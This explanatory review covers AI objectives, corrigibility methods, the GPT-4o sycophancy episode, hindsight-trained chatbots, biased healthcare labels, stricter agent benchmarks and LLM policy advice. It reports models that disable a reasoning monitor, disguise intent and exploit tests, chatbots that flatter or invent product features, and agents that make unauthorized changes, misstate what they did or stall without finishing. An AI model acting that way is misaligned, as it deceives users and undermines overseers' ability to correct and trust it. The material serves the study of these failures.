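Flattery: (0.9 × 10) − 1 = 8

A causally indifferent agent treats the probability of a shutdown request as fixed, whatever it does. With the probability held at one half, flattery scores (0.5 × 10) − 1 = 4, so the chatbot does not flatter. Carey and Everitt identify causal indifference as a path-specific objective that excludes the causal path from the agent's action to the request.

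An older method, utility indifference, compensates the agent for the reward it loses when someone shuts it down. The agent then effectively plans as if no shutdown request will come, so it may build helper programs that nobody can switch off. A causally indifferent agent gives weight both to the case where a request comes and to the case where it doesn't, so it has a reason to keep itself and its helpers ready to stop.

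Manipulation may still happen for other reasons. If flattery earned the chatbot an extra point instead of costing one, flattery would score 6 against 5, and the chatbot would flatter its users even with the probability held fixed. Some users would then continue conversations they would have been better off ending. Carey and Everitt construct a formal example in which manipulation raises the agent's ordinary reward and leaves the person no better off than if the agent had shut down.

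The idea comes from *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* (Taylor, 2016), which used the agent's own behaviour as the default. This can lead to strange plans. In one of Taylor's examples, an AI can shut down at once, press its own shutdown button, make 10 paperclips and have someone press the button, or destroy the button and make 9. If nobody presses the button, the AI's score is the number of paperclips. If somebody does, the AI scores 10 for shutting down at once, 5 for pressing the button itself and nothing for making paperclips.

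No single action remains best once the AI plans to take it. If the AI plans to make 10 paperclips, it should expect someone to press the button, so shutting down at once would score more. But once it plans to shut down at once, it should expect nobody to press the button, so making paperclips would score more. The only stable plan is to choose between the two at random with equal probability. An outside default, such as another policy the designer trusts, avoids this circularity.

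A commenter on Taylor's post raised another problem. If a coin toss determines whether somebody will press the button, an agent that ignores the button's effects will ignore the coin too. People might prefer an agent that treated the coin's result as a warning and prepared its work for the button press, without trying to change whether the button gets pressed.

### Recent training methods

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) uses a similar calculation to make agents accept changes to their goals. The method lets the agent refuse any change without penalty, then scores every action as if the agent had refused. A small bonus for accepting makes acceptance the better choice.

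In one of Hudson's examples, an agent heads for a target and may receive a shutdown request on the way, unless it first makes a detour to press a button that blocks such requests. With a target worth 10 points, a detour that costs 1, an even chance of a request and a bonus of 0.1, the scores would be:

| Action | Original score | Transformed score |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight and refuse to shut down | 10 | 10 |
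| Go straight and accept | 5 | 10.1 |
| Press the button first and refuse | 9 | 9 |
| Press the button first and accept | 9 | 9.1 |

The agent now goes straight to the target and accepts any request. It avoids the detour because refusing would have been an easier way to stay on, and it has no reason to provoke a request either. As in MONA, the agent considers only the score of its present action, but here the agent, rather than an overseer, forecasts what follows.

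In a simulated grid, agents trained in this way usually behaved as intended, while those trained by standard methods almost never did. Hudson also tested three language models on programming tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests. A monitor read their reasoning and would shut them down if it found they meant to cheat. When Hudson told the models to pass the tests and mentioned that they could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73% of the time. When told to pursue the transformed goal, they disabled it 1% of the time, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%.

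The models still cheated on about 92% of the tasks, because the transformation leaves the original goal in place. They also received the new goal as an instruction, so the experiment doesn't show what they would learn if developers trained them on it. Hudson adds that an agent that doesn't intend to prevent shutdown might still prevent it as a side effect.

Tests of this kind are needed because a causal diagram shows what an objective rewards, but a trained system may not act accordingly. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) calls the analysis of such diagrams descriptive and proposes measuring whether adding an incentive changes what an agent does. If the incentive plays no part in the agent's decisions, adding it will not change the agent's behavior.

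Another proposal removes every causal path from a system's influence on the world back to its training. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe a model that only estimates how likely statements are to be true. Its training depends on a fixed set of data and on initial assumptions, not on what happens after people act on its answers. They call such training "consequence-invariant". If the model forecast a bank run, the forecast might cause one and so prove correct, but training would not reward the model for that.

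The model can still predict the consequences of its own answers. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a 2025 paper on the same design, suggests asking it how likely an event would be if someone deleted its answer unread. The deletion works like a default action. This imagined situation must be consistent with what the model has learned, because any probability could appear valid in an impossible situation.

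Bengio and colleagues prove that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor if certain assumptions hold. The most important assumption is that dangerous predictors are rare among those training could produce, since serious harm would require many coordinated errors. They support it with an argument about the number of possible predictors. A central part of the design is converting ordinary text into suitable training data, and for this they give requirements but no finished method. The proof does not cover harm from honest mistakes, from people who misuse accurate forecasts, or from developers who build the predictor into an agent that pursues its own goals.

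## What human feedback and test scores leave out

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a chatbot's reward depends on which answers people prefer. People usually judge an answer as soon as they have read it, so their ratings can't reflect what happens when somebody later acts on it.

A rater can try to guess the consequences, but the guess may depend on what the chatbot has just said. Suppose a shopper wants a television with 8K resolution, a very sharp picture, and none of the televisions on sale has it. The table gives invented ratings out of 5:

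| Chatbot's answer | Shopper's decision | Rating at once | Rating a week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of them has 8K | Buys nothing | 3 | 3 |
| Television A has 8K | Buys A | 5 | 1 |

The shopper rates both answers honestly, yet training on these immediate ratings would teach the chatbot to lie. MONA also relies on a forecast, but its designer can choose an overseer who knows more than the shopper.

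### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company changed the model's standing instructions on the night of 27 April. It began restoring the previous version the next day and finished about 24 hours later.

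OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Users' ratings probably contributed to the flattery, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

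A small calculation shows how a new signal can have this effect. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while the thumbs signal gives them 5 and 9. If the thumbs signal has weight *w* and the main signal has the rest, the totals are

Honest: 8(1 − w) + 5w = 8 − 3w

Flattering: 6(1 − w) + 9w = 6 + 3w

The flattering answer scores higher than the honest one once *w* exceeds one third. OpenAI does not give the real weights in its account, and it describes its diagnosis as an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used more recent data and its memory of past conversations, and each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

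Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests of ability and behaviour. OpenAI also tried it with a small number of users, measuring their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and how they used the model. These users seemed to like it. But the trial measured much the same thing as the new reward signal, so a model that had learned to please people would do well on both.

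Before releasing one model, OpenAI ran no tests that specifically tracked sycophancy, although its researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because trial users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI then began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It promised to block releases over problems such as deception or personality even when user trials looked good, and to give more weight to what expert testers noticed. It also planned to let some users volunteer to try certain models early.

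An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. The objective would then cover a longer period but still count only how users feel. Someone who leaves a job because a chatbot encouraged it may stay grateful, and the family members who relied on that income don't rate the conversation.

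### Rating advice after seeing what it leads to

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested "reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation", a way to delay the judgment without waiting for real consequences. After the chatbot gives its advice, a simulated customer makes a decision and a language model predicts the result. The judge sees this prediction before rating the advice.

Most of the experiments took place in a simulated shop. Each customer could choose one of three products or buy nothing. The chatbot had a list of the products' features, but the customer had to ask about them. A large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, judged the conversations and predicted the outcomes. Two smaller Llama models learned to give advice by training on 10,000 of its comparisons per task. In one version of the training, the judge compared conversations without seeing how the purchases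 had turned out. In the other, it first saw whether the product met the customer's requirement.

Liang and colleagues scored the real result for the customer as follows:

- Buying nothing scores 0.
- Buying an unsuitable product scores −1.
- Buying a suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid.

A customer who pays £1,000 when a suitable television was available for £800 scores 0.8. When the chatbot was trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose steadily, but this score fell below zero and the chatbot began to invent product features. Satisfaction and the score both rose when it was trained on ratings given with hindsight. Chatbots that recommended restaurants or advised on courses showed the same pattern.

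The researchers then asked 200 people to shop with one of two finished chatbots:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Score for the real result | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from buyers' choices to keep or return the product | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots received nearly the same immediate ratings. Yet people who used the one trained on immediate ratings did worse, on average, than if they had all bought nothing. Hindsight training in the shop also raised the chatbot's average score from 0.44 to 0.50 on separate tests of whether it made things up, while training on immediate ratings lowered it slightly, to 0.43.

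Liang and colleagues show the judge a prediction of the outcome but keep the chatbot's conversation out of the information used to make it. This avoids the problem that Farquhar and colleagues found in their loan office, where a model forecast decisions from the agent's summaries and the agent hid hints in them. The chatbot can still influence what the customer buys, but claiming that a television has 8K does not make the simulator predict a sharper picture.

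Liang and colleagues conclude that the simulator can be wrong without creating an incentive for the chatbot to distort the simulator's predictions. That is true, but the chatbot could still exploit a mistake the simulator already makes. If the simulator wrongly predicts that every television from one brand will be reliable, training will reward the chatbot for recommending that brand.

The simulation also omits some consequences. In the main comparison, the judge learned whether a product met the stated requirement, but not whether it broke after two years or whether the customer could afford it. In the study with people, participants who bought nothing received no further information. If the chatbot had wrongly told them that no television had 8K, they would not have found out, and their later ratings could not have reflected the mistake. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a single simulated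 outcome may be too simple for decisions with several stages.

### Predicting medical spending instead of illness

A later judgment does not help if it measures the wrong outcome. American hospitals and insurers use prediction programs to choose patients for care management, which gives people with complex illnesses extra help from nurses and more appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used programs. The program used a year of insurance claims to predict how much a patient's care would cost the following year, and hospitals treated the prediction as a measure of need.

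In machine learning, a label is the quantity a program learns to predict. In Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Ziad Obermeyer said that cost efficiently summarizes a person's health needs and that many data sets already contain it in usable form.

The study used one large hospital's records from 2013 to 2015, covering 43,539 White patients and 6,079 Black patients. Patients with scores in the top 3% automatically qualified for the extra care. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poor access to transport, discrimination by doctors and distrust of the health system. The cost label could be low either because a patient needed little care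 or because they needed care and did not get it.

The usual checks would have missed this because the program predicted spending well. At the median score, later care cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. As in OpenAI's user trial, the checks measured the same quantity that the system had learned to produce.

To estimate how many people lost out, Obermeyer and colleagues replaced healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two groups were equally sick at the margin. The Black share of those who qualified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This calculation used patients' actual illnesses in the year that the program was trying to predict, which no program could know in advance. For a more realistic comparison, the researchers trained three new programs on the same data and changed only the label:

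| Label | Share of all spending in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic illness in the top 3% | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The top group selected by the program trained on illness accounted for less of the spending and more of the illness, and the Black share of that group was nearly twice as large. None of the three programs used race as an input, so the difference came from the label.

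Doctors also had a say in who joined the care programme, but they corrected little of the error. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random, and 26.9% if those with the most predicted illness had been chosen. A doctor may be unable to see such a pattern. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, makes this point about a tool that warned of sepsis in hundreds of American hospitals. An independent study found that the tool missed two-thirds of cases, but clinicians who saw alerts for one patient at a time could not judge its overall performance.

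### What happened after the 2019 study

The program's manufacturer repeated the analysis on almost 3.7 million patients. At the same scores, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients. Working with the researchers, the manufacturer replaced the cost label with one that combined predicted health and predicted cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They planned further improvements for a future version.

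The company Optum called the researchers' conclusion "misleading", according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, because hospitals were supposed to consider many other factors, especially the doctor's expertise. The enrolment figures weaken that defence, at least for the hospital in the study.

Later researchers have used the same data to study biased labels more generally. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that giving a program more information can make it worse at predicting what people care about. Its main example is a program that predicts arrests as a stand-in for crimes. If two people have the same number of past arrests, the one who lives where police make far more arrests per crime has probably committed fewer crimes but is more likely to be arrested again. Adding the neighbourhood to the program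 therefore improves its predictions of arrests but can worsen its predictions of crimes.

The same reasoning could apply to medical spending. If two patients had the same medical bills last year but one lives far from any clinic, that patient may well be sicker, since it probably took a more serious illness to run up those bills. A program trained on cost could learn that distance lowers spending and give the patient who lives farther away a lower score.

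Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, leaving out an input improves predictions of the true outcome if that input pushes the true outcome and the label in opposite directions when the other inputs are held fixed. Checking this usually requires assumptions, because the true outcome is often missing from the data. Where the data contain several possible labels, researchers can compare them. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, a 2025 study, used a sample of only 1,024 patients from Obermeyer's data to test a method for finding the least biased label.

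### Agent tests that count only the finished task

Scoring AI agents now raises a similar problem. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, reports that most public rankings of agents still use a single score for the outcome. Such a score may miss what an agent did along the way, and can even miss part of the request. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of long computer tasks, gives the example of a user who asks for the shortest walking route. If the test checks only which places the route passes through, an agent can earn credit for a driving route. *OSWorld 2.0* looks for such loopholes, but its main score measures completion, and it reports on safety separately.

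A completion score can also encourage guessing. According to *Designing for Doubt* (2026), some tests of web agents gave zero both to an agent that stopped without finishing and to one that leaked the user's credit card. Suppose an agent is unsure which account a user means. A correct guess earns 1 point, stopping to ask earns 0 and a wrong guess loses *L* points. If the agent guesses correctly with probability *p*, its expected score from guessing is

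p − (1 − p) × L

The agent should guess rather than ask when its chance of being right, *p*, is greater than *L* ÷ (1 + *L*), where *L* is the number of points a wrong guess loses. If a wrong guess loses 9 points, the agent should guess only when it is more than 90% sure. If a wrong guess loses nothing, it should always guess.

### How scores change when tests examine the whole run

τ-bench tests agents as customer service staff for an airline and a shop, largely by checking whether the company's database ends up correct. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, examined the full conversations of three models. They withdrew credit if an agent broke company policy, misstated a policy or a fact, claimed to have done something it had not done, or ignored the customer's wishes or questions. These are the success rates before and after:

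| | GPT-5 | Kimi-K2-Thinking | Mistral-Large-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop, original score | 79% | 61% | 68% |
| Shop, stricter score | 58% | 27% | 16% |
| Airline, original score | 60% | 48% | 40% |
| Airline, stricter score | 44% | 30% | 9% |

Under the stricter score, Mistral fell from second place to third on the shop tasks. The ranking on the airline tasks stayed the same, but Mistral lost more than three-quarters of its successes there. The researchers gave each agent four attempts at every task. GPT-5 succeeded on all four attempts in 58% of the shop tasks under the original score and 24% under the stricter one.

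Many of these violations were false statements that did not damage the database. Mistral, for example, invented flight details and miscalculated refunds. The stricter score treats every violation as equally disqualifying. It also relies on GPT-5 to judge the conversations, including its own. People who checked all 131 airline successes that GPT-5 had rejected agreed with about 94% of those decisions, but this check does not show how many violations GPT-5 missed.

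*Willful Disobedience* (2026) found something similar with an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on a later version of the test. In 48 of the 58 conversations with a perfect score, the model failed to follow at least one required procedure, such as asking for confirmation.

The effect on rankings can be larger when a test counts unauthorized changes. *Task Success Is Not Enough*, whose office tasks come with lists of permitted changes, publishes figures from which the following can be calculated for its eleven models:

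| Model | Goal achieved | Goal achieved with no unauthorized change |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.5% (1st) | 85.5% (1st) |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 90.5% (3rd) | 67.6% (11th) |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.1% (7th) | 81.6% (joint 2nd) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.6% (joint 10th) | 81.1% (5th) |

The order of the middle places means little, because several models finished within a point of each other and each attempted every task only once. Qwen's fall is much too large to dismiss for those reasons. Much of the reordering comes from 45 ambiguous requests. On these, the test automatically treats the goal as achieved but counts any change a model makes before asking a question as a violation.

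Which changes the test should count is also open to dispute. Three people independently reviewed a sample of changes. They reached a clear majority on 78 of them, and that majority agreed with the test on 72. They reached no clear majority on the rest. If only changes visible outside the workplace count, the overall violation rate falls by half, to 7.6%.

Some tests find fewer violations. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on customer management software, agents obeyed every prohibition in 91.2% of 2,640 attempts at tasks with explicit prohibitions. They failed these tasks mostly because they left work unfinished. Part of the difference may arise because the benchmark lists forbidden actions instead of permitted ones, so it can miss harm its designers did not foresee.

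*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) argues that nobody can list every possible side effect, such as an extra item in a shopping basket, before an agent starts. It recommends a separate review of everything the agent did, with a penalty based on how serious any side effect was.

### Agents that avoid harm by not finishing

Counting only damage would be one-sided in the opposite way, because an agent could avoid causing any by doing nothing. *SEAM* (2026) therefore pairs each task that involves a harmful action with a matching harmless task. Many agents finished the harmless tasks and also carried out the harmful ones, even though the danger was visible on screen.

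Some newer models rarely caused the harm partly because they did not finish their tasks. At its high-effort setting, GPT-6.1-sol took the harmful action in 0.2% of runs, but in 93% it looped until it ran out of steps. At low effort, it took the harmful action in 3.6% of runs and completed 83.6% of the matching harmless tasks. A ranking by harm alone would put the high-effort version ahead of the low-effort one.

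Safeguards have the same trade-off. *OSGuard* (2026) added hazards to computer tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could already complete. The model finished 62.2% of them safely and 37.8% unsafely, and did worst where it could delete or overwrite something important. A guardrail that checked its actions made one unsafe run safe and stopped another, but it also stopped a run that would have succeeded, so the share of tasks finished safely did not change.

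In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, telling three models to ask for confirmation before making changes cut unauthorized changes by 52% to 71%, but it also lowered the rate at which they achieved the goal by 13 to 17 percentage points. A test that counted only completed tasks would have shown the lower success rate and missed the drop in unauthorized changes.

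## AI systems that advise on public policy

To get policy advice from an AI system, a government can have programmers write a formula for a good outcome and let the system search for the policy that scores highest, or an official can ask a language model a question in ordinary words. The formula specifies which consequences count, so anyone can work out what it omits. An official's question usually leaves this unspecified, so the answer depends on which consequences the model's training and the question's wording cause it to include.

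### Tax rates learned from a formula

*The AI Economist* (2020) describes a small simulated economy in which one learning program, the planner, sets income tax rates. Other programs play workers, who gather materials, trade and build houses, and who change their behaviour as taxes change. The planner's objective is

equality × productivity

Productivity is the workers' total income. Equality is 1 if everyone has the same amount of money and 0 if one worker has all of it. With only two workers, who have incomes *a* and *b* after tax, where *a* is the larger, the objective becomes

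(1 − (a − b) ÷ (a + b)) × (a + b) = 2b

The planner would then just try to raise the poorer worker's income. If that income rose from 10 to 15 because the worker gave up their evenings, the score would rise from 20 to 30, with no deduction for the lost evenings.

Compared with a free market without taxes, the learned tax schedule raised equality by 47% and lowered productivity by 11%. The product of the two rose by about 31% (1.47 × 0.89 ≈ 1.31).

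A follow-up paper, *The AI Economist* (2021), also tried a different objective, a sum of the workers' well-being in which poorer workers count for more:

W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + …, with each weight w proportional to 1 ÷ income

Here u rises with a worker's money and falls with how much they work, so this formula does count evenings spent working. Changing the objective also changed how two human-designed taxes ranked. A schedule based on the work of the economist Emmanuel Saez always beat the US federal schedule on well-being, but the federal schedule often won on equality times productivity. The planner beat both on whichever objective the researchers chose, so its success can't show which objective is better.

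Neither formula includes anything the government buys. The simulation returns tax revenue directly to the workers in equal shares, so it contains no hospitals or schools, and no one too old to work. It does count both the taxpayer's money and the recipient's, unlike the accounts of smoking that covered only the treasury's.

### Scoring packages of rules

Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, looked for ways to limit three harms that generative AI might cause through the media: political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism. Members of the public had suggested 31 measures against political manipulation alone, which can form more than two billion different packages. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best packages it has found, searched for high values of

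score = α × (fall in harm) − β × (cost) + γ × (public rating)

The researchers estimated the fall in harm by having a language model rewrite short stories about the harm as if the package were in force. OpenAI's o3-mini then rated how severe the harm was in each version and how many people it affected. The researchers rated each measure from 1 to 3 for the burden on whoever had to carry it out, and marked some measures as illegal or technically impossible. The public rating is how far people agreed with a measure multiplied by how urgent they thought it was, with a maximum of 21.

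The formula adds up the costs in a package but averages its public ratings. Requiring news publishers to disclose their use of AI costs 1 and has a rating of 19.7. Adding digital literacy lessons, which cost 3 and have a rating of 18.0, raises the package's cost to 4 and lowers its rating to 18.9, although people strongly support both measures. The package can include the lessons only if they reduce harm enough to offset both changes.

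The weights had a large effect on the packages that the search found:

| Weights on harm, cost and public rating | Average number of measures | Fall in severity, on a 5-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| About equal | 1 | 1.28 |
| 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 | 5 | 1.58 |
| 0.5, 0.5 and 0 | 3 | 1.67 |
| 1, 0 and 0 | 11 | 1.76 |

When only harm counted, one package against sensationalism contained 12 measures, four of which the researchers considered unworkable.

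The cost term counts only the cost to the party that has to act. If publishers had to check every story and passed the expense on to readers, the readers' loss would not be counted. The harm term leaves out any benefit a measure has beyond reducing the harm under study. Fact-checking every story was on the list for all three harms, but a search over one harm at a time compared its full cost with only part of its benefit. The researchers also ran a search over all three harms together. With equal weights, it chose about eight of the 62 measures, only two of them from the unemployment list.

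Barnett and colleagues call the work a proof of concept and stress that it estimates perceived harm, not actual harm. The stories are set only about five years ahead, and the people who first rated such stories hardly agreed with one another. Still, a policymaker who dislikes a recommendation can see which term produced it and change the weights.

### Dividing a social budget

In *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026) used a short prompt to ask GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 to divide the social budgets of Spain ($390 billion) and Germany ($1.2 trillion) among twelve areas. Each model divided each budget six times, producing 48 allocations in total.

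On average, the models gave pensions and older people 15.3% of the Spanish budget and 14.1% of the German one. Real European budgets give them 40% to 45%. Claude came closest, with 25.6% for Spain, and GPT-4o was furthest away, with 7.9%. An even split among twelve areas would give each 8.3%, so GPT-4o's figure may reflect the number of areas more than any judgment about pensions.

Part of the gap arises because the reference shares cover fewer categories than the models' budgets. They include pensions, health, family, unemployment, disability and housing, and their midpoints add up to 93.5%. That leaves 6.5% for everything else on the models' list, including education, justice, the environment and migration. Social spending statistics generally leave out most education, but the models had to fund it from the same total.

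A fairer test is to look only at the five areas for which the paper gives both figures and ask how each side divided the money among them. The table uses the midpoints of the reference ranges, and the Spanish averages where the paper separates the countries:

| Area | Models, share of whole budget | Reference, share of whole budget | Models, share of these five | Reference, share of these five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
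| Pensions and older people | 15.3% | 42.5% | 26% | 49% |
| Health | 18.6% | 27.5% | 31% | 32% |
| Employment | 11.2% | 5.5% | 19% | 6% |
| Housing | 8.7% | 2% | 15% | 2% |
| Family | 5.9% | 9% | 10% | 10% |

The shortfalls in health and family spending almost disappear. The pension shortfall shrinks but remains large, and the models still give far more to housing and employment than real budgets do.

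Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán suggest that the models reflect public debate, in which people discuss housing and youth unemployment more than pensions already promised. That may be right, but the Spanish prompt also mentioned a housing crisis and 28% youth unemployment. The prompt can't be the whole explanation, because it mentioned ageing and underfunded long-term care too. The researchers did not test a prompt without these descriptions.

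The experiment shows what the models would fund but not which consequences they considered. Giving pensions 15.3% of the Spanish budget would take more than $100 billion a year from older people who have planned their lives around that money. The models had to justify each allocation in a sentence or two, but they did not have to say who would lose. They may have ignored the pensioners' loss, or treated the budget as new money with no existing commitments. Real budgets don't show the right answer either, because they reflect old promises and the votes of older people as well as need.

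Some answers also varied between runs, with DeepSeek giving health anything from 7% to 24% of the Spanish budget. Officials might still follow such advice without noticing its slant. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán describe an earlier experiment by Fisher and colleagues in which people who talked to a politically biased model moved their own division of a public budget towards the model's bias, whatever their politics.

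### Voting in someone's long-term interest

A designer can specify part of the boundary around which consequences count and leave the rest to the model. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), for example, specified the time horizon. GPT-4o invented 100 American voters, and four models then voted on policy proposals on each voter's behalf. Ten proposals were contested, such as a higher minimum wage, and five concerned matters on which experts largely agree, such as vaccination.

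As a "delegate", a model predicted how the person would vote. As a "trustee", it estimated how well off the person would be after a yes vote and after a no vote. In one version it gave each outcome a score from 0 to 100 for each of the next six five-year periods, and the vote went to the option with the higher total:

U = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅

The researchers chose α, between 0 and 1, to set how much later periods count. Suppose a yes vote scores 40 in the first period, 50 in the second and 60 in each of the last four, while a no vote scores 50 in all six. With α = 1, every period counts equally and yes wins by 330 to 300. With α = 0.5, each period counts half as much as the one before, and no wins by 98.4 to 93.1.

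When the later periods counted heavily, trustee votes moved towards expert opinion. Support for limiting carbon emissions rose from 75% of voters under the delegate method to nearly 100%. But on the contested proposals, the votes moved towards the model's default answer, the one it gave when no voter was specified. Agreement with this default rose from 63% to 83% for GPT-4o and from 57% to 72% for Claude Sonnet. The change was largest for Republican voters, whose agreement with the models' defaults rose from 19% to 62%. Among Democrats, agreement fell from 92% to 86%.

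These figures combine the effects of two changes. A trustee estimates welfare, whereas a delegate predicts a vote, and the trustee also gives weight to the distant future. The voters were invented, so nobody can check whether the trustee votes would have served them.

The formula makes the treatment of time explicit, but not which consequences the model counted in each score between 0 and 100. The model may or may not have included the taxes that pay for a policy, or its effects on the voter's children. The thirty-year limit can also include a policy's costs but exclude its benefits. Under one proposal, for a government pension for everyone over 65, a 30-year-old would pay in for all thirty years and receive nothing until five years after the count ended.

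On that proposal, 98% to 100% of trustee votes matched the model's default, compared with 65% to 89% of delegate votes. If the default was yes, as seems likely, the scores probably reflect a general opinion of pensions more than a count of what each voter would pay and receive.

### Predicting what a policy did

Good advice also requires correct predictions, and some policies have surprising effects. When Israeli daycare centres began to fine parents who collected their children late, more parents came late. Yanjie He (2026), in *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong*, tested four models on 40 policies whose effects researchers had already measured. The test used five prompt styles, each repeated ten times, for a total of 8,000 trials.

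The models were right 79.6% of the time, while three people with backgrounds in economics, statistics and medicine scored 63% to 65%. But the models' overall score includes 14 yes-or-no questions, on which they scored 98.7%. The correct answer to all of these was no, so a program that always answered no would have scored 100%. The other 26 questions asked whether an outcome would have risen, fallen or stayed about the same without the policy, and the models scored 69.3% on them.

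On the 26 harder questions, the models did about equally well on surprising results (69%) and obvious ones (68.2%), although the paper argues that models fail when the truth runs against intuition. Prompting for step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 26.7 percentage points on the obvious cases but by only 13.8 on the surprising ones. Most models failed on a few surprising cases, and answers about the daycare fines were right only 39% of the time. GPT-5.2, the best of the four models, answered 94.3% of the harder questions correctly, so newer models may have largely overcome this weakness.

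Every question in the test named the outcome to predict. For California's 1988 tobacco programme, a model could correctly answer that people would have smoked more without it. The question gave no reason to consider the smokers' extra years of life, their pensions or their later medical care. A model could therefore get a perfect score and still leave out most of what matters in judging whether a policy is worth having.

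### A government stops pricing cleaner air

Governments also change which consequences they count, and an AI system that works from official documents can adopt the change. In January 2026, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued *New Source Performance Standards Review for Stationary Combustion Turbines* (2026), a rule that set new limits on pollution from combustion turbines, which mostly burn gas to generate electricity. In the accompanying economic analysis, EPA (2026) announced that it was "no longer monetizing benefits from PM2.5 and ozone", meaning it would stop giving a dollar value to the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, though it would still report emissions in tons.

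The rule tightens some limits and loosens others. New turbines that are large and efficient but run less than 45% of the time may now emit more nitrogen oxides, gases that help to form both ozone and fine particles. EPA compared the rule with what would otherwise have happened between 2025 and 2032. The dollar figures use a 3% discount rate, and the totals in tons come from adding up EPA's yearly figures:

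| | If companies build two of the efficient turbines every five years | If they build four |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of meeting the tighter limits | $19.4 million | $19.4 million |
| Savings from the looser limits | $53.2 million | $106.4 million |
| **Net saving** | **$33.8 million** | **$87.0 million** |
| Change in nitrogen oxides | 765 tons less | 220 tons more |

The rule looks best in dollar terms when it produces the most pollution. The analysis also counts savings and emissions over different periods. The savings include fuel over each turbine's thirty-year life, but EPA's emission figures stop in 2032, even though the same turbines will keep polluting. After 2032, the analysis also leaves out the pollution reductions from the tighter limits and the continuing cost of achieving them. It describes the harm from extra nitrogen oxides and ammonia but doesn't estimate its dollar value.

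EPA argues that its earlier estimates gave the public a false sense of precision. Those estimates often relied on an average benefit per ton of pollution avoided, although a ton released near a city does more harm than one released in a desert, and the effects of pollution at low concentrations are harder to measure. These difficulties are real, but EPA is also uncertain how many efficient turbines companies will build, and it handled that uncertainty by giving a range.

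*How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, from the Washington research institute Resources for the Future, similarly objects that the agency treats uncertainty as a reason to leave out benefits but not costs. Federal guidance calls for ranges and probabilities for both, and EPA had published them for health benefits for decades. Scientific panels had repeatedly reviewed and supported its methods. The institute also rejects the idea that air meeting the national standard is harmless, because most evidence shows no safe level of fine particles.

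The turbine rule's effect on health is small and could be positive or negative. An earlier proposal for tighter limits had estimated health benefits of up to $670 million, according to E&E News' *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule*. The change also extends beyond turbines. The New York Times' *E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution* (2026) cites an internal email saying that the same language would go into the analyses for all proposals from EPA's air office. EPA released its *Regulatory Impact Analysis for the Final Repeal of Amendments* (2026), on mercury and other toxic pollution from power plants, in February. According to a passage quoted in Inside Climate News' *Without Weighing Costs to Public Health, EPA Rolls Back Air Pollution Standards*, EPA "did not quantify or monetize" the health effects of fine particles in that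 analysis.

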